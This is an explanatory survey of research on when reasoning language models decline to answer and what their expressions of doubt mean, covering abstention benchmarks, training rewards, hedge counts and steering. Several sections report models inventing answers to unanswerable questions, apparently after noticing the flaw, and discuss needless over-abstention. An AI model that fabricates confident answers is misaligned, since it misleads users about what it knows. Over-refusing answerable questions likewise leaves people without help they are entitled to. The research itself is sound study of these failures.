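Declining is worthwhile only if wrong answers lose points. If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t, the penalty for a wrong answer must be t/(1 − t) points, which comes from solving the earlier threshold rule, t = λ/(1 + λ), for the penalty λ. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2 points on average (0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2).

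RLVR sets the penalty for wrong answers to zero, so the threshold is zero too. In the earlier formula, the push towards a response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose a model declines a question 20% of the time and gets it right in half of its other attempts. The average reward is 0.4, so the push towards declining is 0.2 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.08, and training makes declining less likely. If the model never gets the question right, every response earns 0 and there is no push. The pressure against declining therefore comes from questions the model can sometimes solve. Whether the habit of answering carries over to questions that nobody could solve is an empirical question.

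### Reasoning models against their counterparts

The broadest test is *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Some are about facts that may have changed since training, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of a drug prescribed at 5mg/kg. For maths and science, the researchers also took ordinary problems and deleted everything before the final question. Their main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstains when it should.

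Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built on. The comparison paired DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. Abstention fell even on maths and science, where reasoning models are supposed to be strongest. But both reasoning models were trained to imitate another model's traces, not with reinforcement learning, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about RLVR.

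The developers of the Tülu 3 models released a checkpoint after each stage of training, which lets us compare abstention between stages. Starting from the base model Llama 3.1 8B, they applied supervised fine-tuning, then training on human preferences, then RLVR on maths and on instructions that software can check. Tülu 3 is not a reasoning model in the sense used here, since it doesn't write long traces. Abstention improved on most kinds of question over the first two stages, though it dropped sharply on questions with missing context. Overall abstention then fell after RLVR. The same pattern appeared at 70 billion parameters.

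*AbstentionBench* gave reasoning models 4,000 tokens to think and then forced a final answer, which could turn an unfinished trace into a guess. This cutoff doesn't seem to explain the result, because raising s1.1's budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved accuracy but left abstention flat on one maths set and made it worse on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

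GPT-5.4, a more recent model, shows the same tendency in a very different task. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction for a robot, some of which mentioned an object that wasn't there or could refer to several objects. GPT-5.4 abstained less often as its reasoning effort rose from none to high. This comparison uses the same model throughout, so it isolates the effect of reasoning longer, not of training.

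Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared six reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was much wider in the reasoning models, which they attribute to reasoning training. But a gap can also widen because answering improves, so the gap alone doesn't prove that abstention got worse. The instruction-tuned models abstained better than they answered, while the reasoning models answered better than they abstained.

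The evidence from code is more mixed. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 models on 270 programming requests that nobody can satisfy, such as a request to use a software package that doesn't exist. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B refused 14% of them, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size, refused 47%. But Qwen2.5-Coder specialises in code, so it may have refused more because it is better at identifying which packages exist. MiniMax-M3, a much larger reasoning model, refused 60%, which tied for the highest rate in the study, so reasoning training doesn't prevent a model from refusing.

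Only 1 of the 1,547 responses that models in this study gave to solvable versions of the requests was a wrongful refusal. Dasu and colleagues count a response as a hallucination, not a refusal, if it warns that a package may not exist and then writes the code anyway. *AbstentionBench* accepts caveats as abstention, so it might have counted some of these responses as abstentions.

### Is some abstention needless?

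These comparisons use the instruction-tuned model as the standard for how often a model should decline. If instruction tuning has taught it to decline questions it could answer, some of the drop in declining after reasoning training may be an improvement.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic questions that all had definite answers. The models had to reason step by step and then choose "True" or "False". When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of questions on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. Ling and colleagues call this abstention inflation and conclude that the extra option, not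 genuine uncertainty, triggers it.

That conclusion is hard to accept in full. When the models had to answer the questions they had declined, with the third option removed, they got about 66% right. Guessing would get 50%, so if the models either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew about a third of these answers. They got about 79% right across all the questions, so they did tend to decline the harder ones. Under the scoring rule with t = 0.75, answering the declined questions would average 0.66 − 0.34 × 3 = −0.36 points each, so declining would be the right policy.

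In both logic datasets, "Unknown" is one of the original labels and marks a conclusion that the premises neither prove nor refute. A model that picks it after failing to find a proof may be making an ordinary logical mistake, not declining to answer. This would explain why the models, when asked, nearly always attributed their "Unknown" answers to the question being unanswerable, and why an "Unknown" option had little effect on four-way multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects.

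Ling and colleagues compared three versions of Olmo-3-7B by converting the activations at each layer into scores for the next token. Adding an "Unknown" option raised the score for "Unknown" most in the version with supervised instruction tuning, less in the base model, and least in a version trained from the base model by reinforcement learning. In the Gemma 4 family, instruction-tuned models chose "Unknown" more often than base models at small sizes, but the difference largely disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters. Some of the abstention in an instruction-tuned baseline, particularly a small one, may therefore come from a tendency to choose the non-committal option.

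This probably does not explain the drop in *AbstentionBench*. Most abstentions there were warranted, and a combined score that also penalises needless abstention fell in the reasoning models too.

### Putting unanswerable questions into training

If RLVR discourages declining because declining is never rewarded, the obvious remedy is to include questions where it is rewarded. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tried this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* with four models that were not yet reasoning models. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition maths problems with a correctness reward, and every prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

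Refusals on unanswerable questions fell for all four models with ordinary training, and Song and colleagues put the largest falls at more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from refusing 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems to 8%, a fall of 73%. Song and colleagues call this the hallucination tax, and count any substantive answer to an unanswerable question as a hallucination. The percentages make the change sound larger than it is because refusal rates started low, averaging between 0% and 20% across three test sets.

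Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) is a set of ordinary math problems that the model o3-mini altered to make them unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary number or adding a contradiction. The reward is 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or declining to answer an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares ordinary training with training in which SUM problems replaced 10% of the data.

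| Model | Refusals: word problems | Refusals: factual questions | Refusals: SUM test | Accuracy: GSM8K | Accuracy: AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

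In three of the four models, this raised the refusal rate well above its original level. The smallest model learned to refuse only when 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on answerable maths problems mostly fell by 0 to 5 points. The larger falls on AMC 2023 are less worrying because that set has only 40 problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost the most accuracy there even though it hardly refused more often.

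This reward still doesn't penalise wrong answers more than refusals, so it gives no incentive to decline a hard question that the model can recognise as answerable. The incentive to refuse depends on the chance that the question is unanswerable. If a model couldn't distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions and 10% were unanswerable, refusing would earn 0.1 on average and answering would earn 0.9 times its accuracy on the answerable ones. Refusing would be the better choice only if that accuracy were below about 11%. At 50% unanswerable, refusing everything would earn at least as much as answering everything, however good the model was at maths. That may be why accuracy fell at that ratio, from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B.

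Song and colleagues trained their models only on maths, so they argue that the jump in refusals on factual questions shows the models reasoning about the limits of their knowledge. But all 1,032 factual questions were unanswerable, so a model that had learned to refuse every question that wasn't maths would score 100%. We would need results on answerable factual questions to know whether the 99% refusal rate is an improvement.

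### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

A model might answer an unanswerable question because it doesn't notice the flaw, or it might notice and answer anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that reasoning models often notice the flaw and still answer. They gave SUM problems to five reasoning models, three distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two from the Qwen3 family, and allowed up to 10,000 tokens per response.

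Many failures were unfinished responses rather than wrong answers. R1-Distill-Llama-8B declined 17% of the test problems and invented missing details to reach an answer on 28%. It never finished the other 55%, often returning repeatedly to the same gap in the question. Dasu and colleagues saw something similar in code, where MiniMax-M3 used up its 16,384 tokens without answering 28 of 361 prompts. Five of those remained unanswered with 131,072 tokens. A low abstention rate therefore doesn't always mean a high rate of false statements.

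Liu and colleagues looked for signs that the models recognized a question as unanswerable by interrupting the failed traces at points such as each "wait" and asking for an immediate answer. The model could correctly reply "I don't know" at such a point in more than half of the traces that never finished, and in a notable share of those that ended in an invented answer. The models could also usually explain what was wrong with the question, but the prompt for this explanation revealed that the question was unanswerable.

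Their other evidence avoids this problem. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions while the model reasoned. Its accuracy rose as the trace went on and in most models exceeded 80% by the end. So the activations contain information about whether a question is answerable, but "knowingly" may be too strong a word. At the interruptions, traces that later failed produced "I don't know" less often than successful ones, and with lower token probabilities, which is also the pattern an undecided model would show.

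Their remedy uses the probe as a trigger. At the end of each segment of the trace, the probe estimates the chance that the question is unanswerable. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software inserts a paragraph warning that the question may lack information and telling the model to write "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on anything missing. It can also end the trace early. This changes the text and not the activations, so it isn't steering. The results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on SUM separate the two parts:

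| Intervention | Declined | Invented an answer | Never finished | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% | 69.7% |
| Warning only | 49.7% | 16.2% | 34.2% | 69.0% |
| Early exit only | 43.5% | 35.2% | 21.3% | 70.0% |
| Both | 73.9% | 14.8% | 11.3% | 67.3% |

Ending the trace early without a warning produced more refusals but also more invented answers. Combining early stopping with the warning lowered accuracy on answerable problems by about two points. Triggering the warning with the probe also worked better than waiting for the model to write "I don't know" at an interruption. Waiting brought refusals to only 41.6%. The increase in refusals was smallest for the models that already declined most often, with Qwen3-14B rising from 54.2% to 78.2%.

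Tsvilodub and colleagues instead train the model to stop once it has noticed. They found that reasoning models needed at most about the first quarter of a trace to identify the missing information. Their reward, SURE (sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency), is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where n is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information, as judged by another language model. A model that notices the gap at sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then correctly declines earns 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12, it earns about 0.92. It could also raise its reward by putting off any mention of the gap, but in practice training mainly shortened the traces.

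SURE, which includes a reward for efficiency, was tested on four reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained on data that was about 60% unanswerable. Recall on questions calling for abstention rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points according to the results section, or 14.7% according to the abstract, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. A plain correctness reward on the same data also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. As with SUM, much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on questions where declining is the right answer, although the paper's title emphasizes the efficiency reward. That reward had a clearer effect on trace length for unanswerable questions, which fell from 1,261 tokens to 591 with SURE but only to 1,170 with the plain reward.

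## Do words of doubt in a reasoning trace mean anything?

Words of doubt carry some information about errors. Reasoning models get more questions wrong when their traces contain hedges, and in at least one model "Wait" appears more often after a mistake than after a correct step. But much of this doubt is about correct reasoning, or comes after the answer has stopped changing. Models also change course when someone else inserts doubt, whether or not the doubt is justified.

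### Counting hedges

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, predict errors from the text of a single trace. They count hedges, such as "maybe" and "not sure", and phrases that announce a check, such as "let me check" and "substitute back". Their hedge-to-verify ratio is

HVR = hedges / (checks + 1)

The score is the number of hedges divided by one more than the number of checks, so a trace with six hedges scores 2 if it has two checks and 1 if it has five. This assumes that checking settles some of the doubt. Models phrase doubt differently, so each one gets its own word lists. Several language models propose seed words, and software then sorts common phrases from 90 of the scored model's traces by whether their meaning is closer to the hedging seeds or the checking seeds. This doesn't require knowing which answers were right.

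The test covered seven reasoning models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. For three of the models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), Pandey and colleagues could see only the providers' summaries of the traces. About a quarter of all traces contained no hedges, and 96.1% of those led to a right answer. Overall accuracy seems to have been about 80%, so traces with at least one hedge would still have been right about 75% of the time. Hedges are therefore only weak evidence of a wrong answer, although their absence is a good sign that the answer is right.

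Pandey and colleagues also rechecked the 54 hedge-free answers marked wrong, and attributed all but eight to faulty grading or ambiguous questions. That would raise accuracy on the hedge-free answers from 96.1% to 99.4%. But the recheck could only raise the figure, because it left out answers marked right, and the same check would presumably have raised accuracy on the hedged traces too.

The share of traces without hedges varies widely by model. 53.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries had no hedges, compared with 4.3% of Qwen3 4B's full traces. Only seven of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 775 summaries had none, and four of those seven led to a right answer.

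As a way of ranking answers, HVR did about as well as stated confidence, with an average AUROC of 0.751 against 0.745. Putting the two on a common scale and adding them gave 0.790, so they seem to carry partly different information. (Combining stated confidence with the length of the trace gave 0.775, and the difference was not statistically significant.)

Hard questions may produce both hedges and errors, in which case HVR might show only that a question is hard. That would still help a user decide which answers to check, but it wouldn't mean that a hedge marks a faulty piece of reasoning. To find out whether it does, we need to compare different traces for the same question.

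d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, made this comparison, although they counted changes of strategy and not hedges. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO to reason before answering, and had GPT-4o flag traces in which a cue such as "Wait" accompanied a switch to a different approach. On maths, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was right in 14% of traces with a switch and 33% of those without. Allowing for the problem and the sampling temperature cut this gap from 18 points to 8. Difficulty therefore explains more than half of the gap, but even on the same problem, a trace with a switch was less likely to be right.

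The headline comparison, 2.6% against 16.4%, is less informative because it pools maths with sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved and where it switched strategy most often. The models were also weak, so a stronger reasoning model might make better use of a change of strategy. Training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's maths accuracy only from 31% to 35%.

### Doubt after the answer has settled

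A hedge can't help a model find its answer if the model has already settled on one. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where this happens in three reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B). They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the answer and the probability of its first token. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises this probability the most. In gpt-oss-20b's maths traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled on an answer in one step.

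Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after only 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. On maths problems, gpt-oss-20b began many of its sentences after the boundary with hedging words, but its answer hardly ever changed. This fits Cheng and colleagues' earlier finding that most traces contain only one distinct answer, however often the model writes "Wait" after proposing it.

Before the boundary, the uncertainty was more often real. In a good proportion of its maths traces, gpt-oss-20b first favoured an answer other than its final one, with an average probability of 0.69. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. HVR counts a "maybe" the same whether it comes before or after the boundary. It can still predict errors, since a model may hedge more on hard questions even if the hedges themselves have no effect.

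Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer. To test this, they altered numbers at random in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition maths problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after the boundary. When they altered half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

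This comparison is somewhat lopsided, because altering the earlier text also meant removing everything after the boundary, while altering the later text left the earlier text intact. If altering the later text changes the answer in 28% of cases, the model is still using that text. It would be safer to say that the text the model normally writes after the boundary doesn't change its answer, though different text there might.

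The later text could also affect confidence, as Scalena and colleagues suggest. This would fit Yoon and colleagues' finding that, on factual questions, stated confidence became more accurate as the trace went on while the answers hardly improved. A late "maybe" might therefore help the model judge how far to trust its answer, even if it doesn't improve the answer.

### Where "Wait" comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models and found that reinforcement learning rarely introduces it, although people often take its appearance during that training as a sign that a model has learned to question itself. In 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that hardly ever wrote "wait", accuracy on maths rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of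 the runs. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens.

The word "wait" seems to come mainly from training data that contains reasoning traces. Of 14 models whose base model lacked the word, 13 started using it when developers fine-tuned them on such traces. The frequency of "wait" therefore reflects a model's training data as well as its uncertainty.

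Reinforcement learning can still change how a model uses a word that it used before training. In OLMo-3 7B, "wait" rose from 4.9 to 12.4 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. Its position barely changed, with about 89% of occurrences opening a sentence both before and after training, but its form did. The share written as "Wait," with a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, "Wait, wait" became more common, and sentences beginning with the word shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1.

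This looks like "wait" becoming a filler word, and Kou and colleagues had predicted that it would stop being associated with errors. To test this, they gave the model a series of correct steps, with or without one inserted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences.

| OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
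| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

Contrary to the prediction, the word separated errors from correct steps better after training than before, though it also appeared more often when nothing was wrong. The balance between hits and false alarms changed much less when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on traces.

Even after training, most occurrences of "wait" could be false alarms, because correct steps usually outnumber errors. Suppose 100 steps in 1,000 contain an error. At the rates in the table, "wait" would follow about 74 of the errors and 229 of the 900 correct steps, so only 24% of its occurrences would follow an error.

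### Why writing doubt down might help

If doubt is so often misplaced, why should a model write it at all? *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* argues that writing doubt down makes it available to later steps. A language model chooses each token on the basis of the text so far. Suppose that somewhere in its activations it has an estimate that the reasoning is going wrong. According to the paper, this estimate can't influence later steps while it stays internal. If the model writes "Wait, is that correct?", the doubt becomes part of the text that every later step depends on. The paper calls this epistemic verbalization, and expresses its benefit as

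H(Y | s, v) ≤ H(Y | s)

Here Y is the correct answer, s is the text so far, v is the written doubt, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Knowing v as well as s can't increase uncertainty about Y on average, and reduces it if v adds information about Y.

The argument is too strong as it stands. The model computes its internal estimate from s, so the estimate contains nothing about Y that s doesn't already determine. Later steps can also use an estimate the model hasn't written down, because a transformer's attention gives later positions access to the activations at earlier ones. Kumaran and colleagues relied on this when they steered Gemma 3 27B at the line break after its answer, which changed the confidence it stated later.

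A weaker and more plausible version is that writing doubt down could make it easier for the model to use, even if it adds no information. If a model forms an estimate at layer 30, later positions can read it only in the layers above that. A written word enters at the first layer and passes through all of them, so the model can process it with more computation.

Reasoning models sometimes correct themselves without seeing an explicit error. One paper used GPT-5 to identify traces that took a wrong turn, corrected it and reached the right answer. In four reasoning models from the Qwen3 and R1-Distill families, doubt alone prompted 22% to 35% of these corrections. Six non-reasoning models recovered from a wrong turn in fewer than 1% of their responses, and they nearly always did so after an explicit error.

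But most of this doubt was misplaced. On average across the four reasoning models, only 24.4% of the corrections prompted by doubt alone came when the reasoning was wrong. The paper argues that frequently misplaced doubt is still better than no doubt at all. That is true if misplaced doubt only adds a few sentences, but not if it leads the model to abandon a right answer.

To show that written doubt has an effect, the researchers took failed maths solutions from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, neither of which is a reasoning model. They cut each solution between 20% and 90% of the way through and let the model continue, with or without a phrase such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." With a minimal cue like this, the models reached the right answer in around 15% of cases, even though the cue didn't identify the mistake. When the cut was at 90%, they almost never reached it without a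 cue. Every solution was wrong to begin with, so the experiment couldn't show whether doubt also turns right answers into wrong ones.

### Inserting doubt regardless of the answer

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro tried the same kind of cue on right and wrong answers alike. After each response, they queried the model again with the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong.

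After the cue, about 23% of the model's wrong answers became right, and about 23% of its right answers became wrong. The cue helped about twice as often as it harmed because the model had about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, reconsidering every answer would help a model that is right less than half the time and hurt one that is right more often. The gains were larger on responses where the token probabilities showed more uncertainty, perhaps because more of those responses were wrong.

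Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested whether doubt changes a decision. They gave nine reasoning models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GLM-Z1 families questions that require several pieces of information, and let them answer directly or call a tool for help. At the end of the model's trace, they inserted either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The text before the inserted sentence was the same in both versions. The model could then continue reasoning before it decided.

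Across both sets of questions, all nine models called the tool more often after the doubtful sentence. The median difference was 20.6 percentage points, and for two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, it was 53 to 70 points. Text at the very end of a trace can therefore change what a model does next. Changing this text requires no access to the model's activations, so it is a natural comparison for steering.

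Saxena and Upadhyay then checked whether decisions changed on the right questions. They counted a change as well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a question it had got wrong unaided, or switched to answering unaided on one it had got right. A median of 42% of the changes were well targeted, only 2 percentage points more than with random selection.

The inserted sentences contain no information about the question, so any targeting has to come from the model. It would need to act on the doubt when its answer was weak and override it when its answer was sound, which these models hardly did. A model that always acted on the doubt would also do no better than random selection. The true figure might be slightly higher than 2 points, because the researchers judged what each model could do unaided from a single attempt. The experiment also did not measure how well models target the doubt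 they write themselves.

### Confidence tags at an error

A more direct test is to place doubt exactly where the mistake is. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) did this with four instruction-tuned models, none of which is a reasoning model. The models solved maths problems in numbered steps. After each step, they wrote their confidence in that step and their confidence that everything so far was right, each as a percentage. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first mistake in each solution.

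The models' reported confidence barely fell when a solution went wrong. At the first error, average confidence that everything so far was right ranged from 95.1% in Qwen2.5-7B to 99.9% in Phi-4. It dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of the errors in Llama-3.1-8B, and at no more than 1.6% in the other three models. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56, so confidence was almost useless for telling wrong steps from right ones.

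Theron then cut solutions just after the first mistake and let the models continue under five conditions. One condition left the models' own confidence figures in place. Three others replaced both figures with 95%, 50% or 10%. The last kept the models' figures but added the sentence "Wait, I think Step k contains an error" after them, with the step's number in place of k. Theron ran each condition twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with an added rule that the model should re-examine its work if its confidence in the solution so far was below 50%. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer, first without the rule and then with it.

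| Model | Own figures | 95% | 50% | 10% | "Wait" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% / 26.2% | 21.2% / 23.0% | 25.9% / 37.2% | 27.5% / 38.0% | 37.0% / 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% / 15.5% | 10.6% / 16.6% | 16.1% / 23.9% | 20.8% / 32.5% | 35.2% / 33.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% / 6.9% | 4.7% / 6.9% | 7.8% / 7.5% | 8.4% / 9.4% | 13.3% / 14.2% |
| Phi-4 | 3.0% / 2.0% | 2.0% / 3.5% | 23.0% / 24.0% | 24.5% / 38.5% | 43.0% / 42.5% |

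Every model corrected more mistakes after a 10% tag than after a 95% tag, with or without the rule. Both tags have the same format, so the difference comes from the number. The "Wait" sentence worked best, which is unsurprising, since it says outright that there is a mistake. With the rule in place, the 10% tag did nearly as well in every model except Mistral. (The results for Phi-4 come from only 25 solutions, so they are much less precise.)

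So these models could often act on doubt they had failed to express, but they also acted on doubt that was unwarranted. With the rule in place, Llama wrote words such as "mistake" or "recalculate" in 92.3% of its continuations after a 10% tag at an error, and in 91.7% after the same tag at a correct step. Without the rule, changing the tag at a correct step from 95% to 10% lowered the share of solutions that ended up correct from 81.8% to 68.8% for Llama, from 93.8% to 75.7% for Phi-4, and only from 92.6% to 89.1% for Qwen.

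Theron uses these results to calculate how accurate a detector must be before it is worth inserting doubt wherever it flags a step. If a fraction p of the flagged steps contain errors, inserting doubt pays when p exceeds

p* = loss / (gain + loss)

where the gain is the improvement at errors and the loss is the damage at correct steps. For Llama without the rule, the gain is 10.2 points and the loss 13.0, so at least 56% of the flags must be right. The threshold is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral.

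On average, 24.4% of doubt-driven corrections in reasoning models targeted reasoning that was actually wrong, which is well below all four thresholds. The thresholds come from different models than the 24.4% average, and unwarranted doubt may harm reasoning models less because they often check an answer and then keep it. Even so, pushing a reasoning model to express more doubt could lower its accuracy unless the added doubt falls on actual errors more often than its existing doubt does.

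## What does steering towards doubt or confidence do to a trace?

Steering towards doubt makes a reasoning model return to its answer more often and write a longer trace, while steering towards confidence shortens the trace. Either can also change the wording. Gentle steering usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but strong steering towards doubt can keep the model from ever finishing, and suppressing doubt tends to lower accuracy on hard problems. None of these experiments measured whether steering brought stated confidence closer to accuracy, so they aren't evidence of better calibration.

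### Three ways to find the direction

One approach is to look for uncertainty in what the model writes. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, collected traces on 500 tasks from three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen-1.5B, Llama-8B and Qwen-14B). GPT-4o labelled passages by what the model was doing, and one label covered passages where the model states how sure it is of its reasoning. The uncertainty direction is a difference in means:

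v = (average activation in passages with this label) − (average activation overall)

Each passage starts one token early, at the point that presumably determines whether the model mentions its uncertainty. To choose a layer, Venhoff and colleagues estimated how much adding v at each one would change the next-token probabilities. On 50 new tasks, adding v raised the share of tokens that expressed uncertainty, and subtracting it lowered that share. So v controls the behaviour used to define it, but this test doesn't measure whether the answers were right. The label also covers statements of confidence, so v may partly represent talking about certainty in general.

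Cheng and colleagues ignore the wording and instead interrupt the trace after a proposed answer to ask the model for a confidence from 0 to 9. Their direction is the difference between the mean activations for high and low ratings, measured at the end of that question. They computed it separately for three sets of maths problems (AIME 2026, GSM8K and OMEGA) and two sets of multiple-choice questions (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro). Within each model, the five directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.85 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles), so they seem to capture much the same thing.

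Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, need no examples of confident or doubtful behaviour. They start from published lists of words that express doubt or certainty and work backwards through the model. To score a possible next word, a model multiplies its final activation, number by number, with a vector u that it stores for that word, and adds up the results. A small push δ at an earlier layer changes the final activation by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each number in the final activation responds to each number at the earlier layer. These responses depend on the text, so the method uses J̄, an average over many ordinary prompts. The push then changes the word's score by about

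u · (J̄δ) = (J̄ᵀu) · δ

This makes J̄ᵀu the direction at the earlier layer that raises the word's score fastest. Suppose the later layers turn a push (a, b) into (b, 2a) on average, and the vector for "unsure" is (1, 0). The push then changes the score for "unsure" by b, so the direction to add at the earlier layer is (0, 1).

Braun and colleagues average these directions over the doubt words and over the certainty words, then take the difference between the two averages. They do this separately for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty, and then make the four resulting directions orthogonal to one another.

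The method used to build a direction affects how surprising its steering results are. Steering with a direction built from doubt words should make such words more likely almost by construction. Cheng and colleagues built their direction from answers to a question they inserted, so it is much less obvious that steering with it would change what a model does when nobody asks for its confidence.

### From stated confidence to "Wait"

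Cheng and colleagues first checked that steering along their direction changes the model's stated confidence. They then tested whether it changes the chance that a word such as "Wait" follows a proposed answer, which they call backtracking. They steered only one token in each test, the last token of the confidence question in the first and the last token of the proposed answer in the second. With their scaling, α = 1 adds a vector as long as the average activation at that point in the model, which is a large change.

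The commitment direction, built for comparison, is the average activation at a trace's last proposal minus the average at earlier proposals. The table gives the effect of α = −1 first, then that of α = +1.

| Model | Direction | Stated confidence, 0–9 | Chance of backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Confidence | −3.5 / +1.2 | +36 / −22 points |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Commitment | −0.5 / +0.6 | +26 / −30 points |
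| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | −3.3 / +1.0 | +42 / −22 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | −0.6 / +0.6 | +40 / −24 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | −5.2 / +0.9 | +40 / −34 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Commitment | −0.3 / +0.3 | +43 / −38 points |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did, though the experimenters had built the commitment direction from the very places where models stop or continue. The reverse didn't hold, since the commitment direction barely moved stated confidence. (These figures are slightly flattering, because they show the best of the five datasets' directions for each measure.)

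Stated confidence fell much further than it rose because most proposals started near the top of the scale. In Olmo, steering towards confidence added 2.5 points to the least confident third of proposals and only 0.4 to the most confident third. Steering towards doubt took 4.1 points from the most confident third and 2.7 from the least confident. Steering in either direction therefore narrowed the range of stated confidence. That needn't change which proposals rank highest, but Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether the steered figures still separated right proposals from wrong ones.

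The confidence and commitment directions are almost unrelated, even though both change how often a model backtracks. Their cosine similarity averages 0.028 in the layers where the confidence direction affects backtracking most, and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also have a similarity near zero. Converting each direction directly into scores for words suggests what it represents. In Olmo, the confidence direction gives high scores to "flawless" and "perfected", and its opposite gives them to "questionable" and "controversial". The commitment direction gives high scores to the first characters of the marker that ends the trace, and its opposite gives them to "However" and "But". Steering can therefore make a model write "Wait" less often without making it state more confidence, so we can't infer a rise in confidence from a drop in backtracking.

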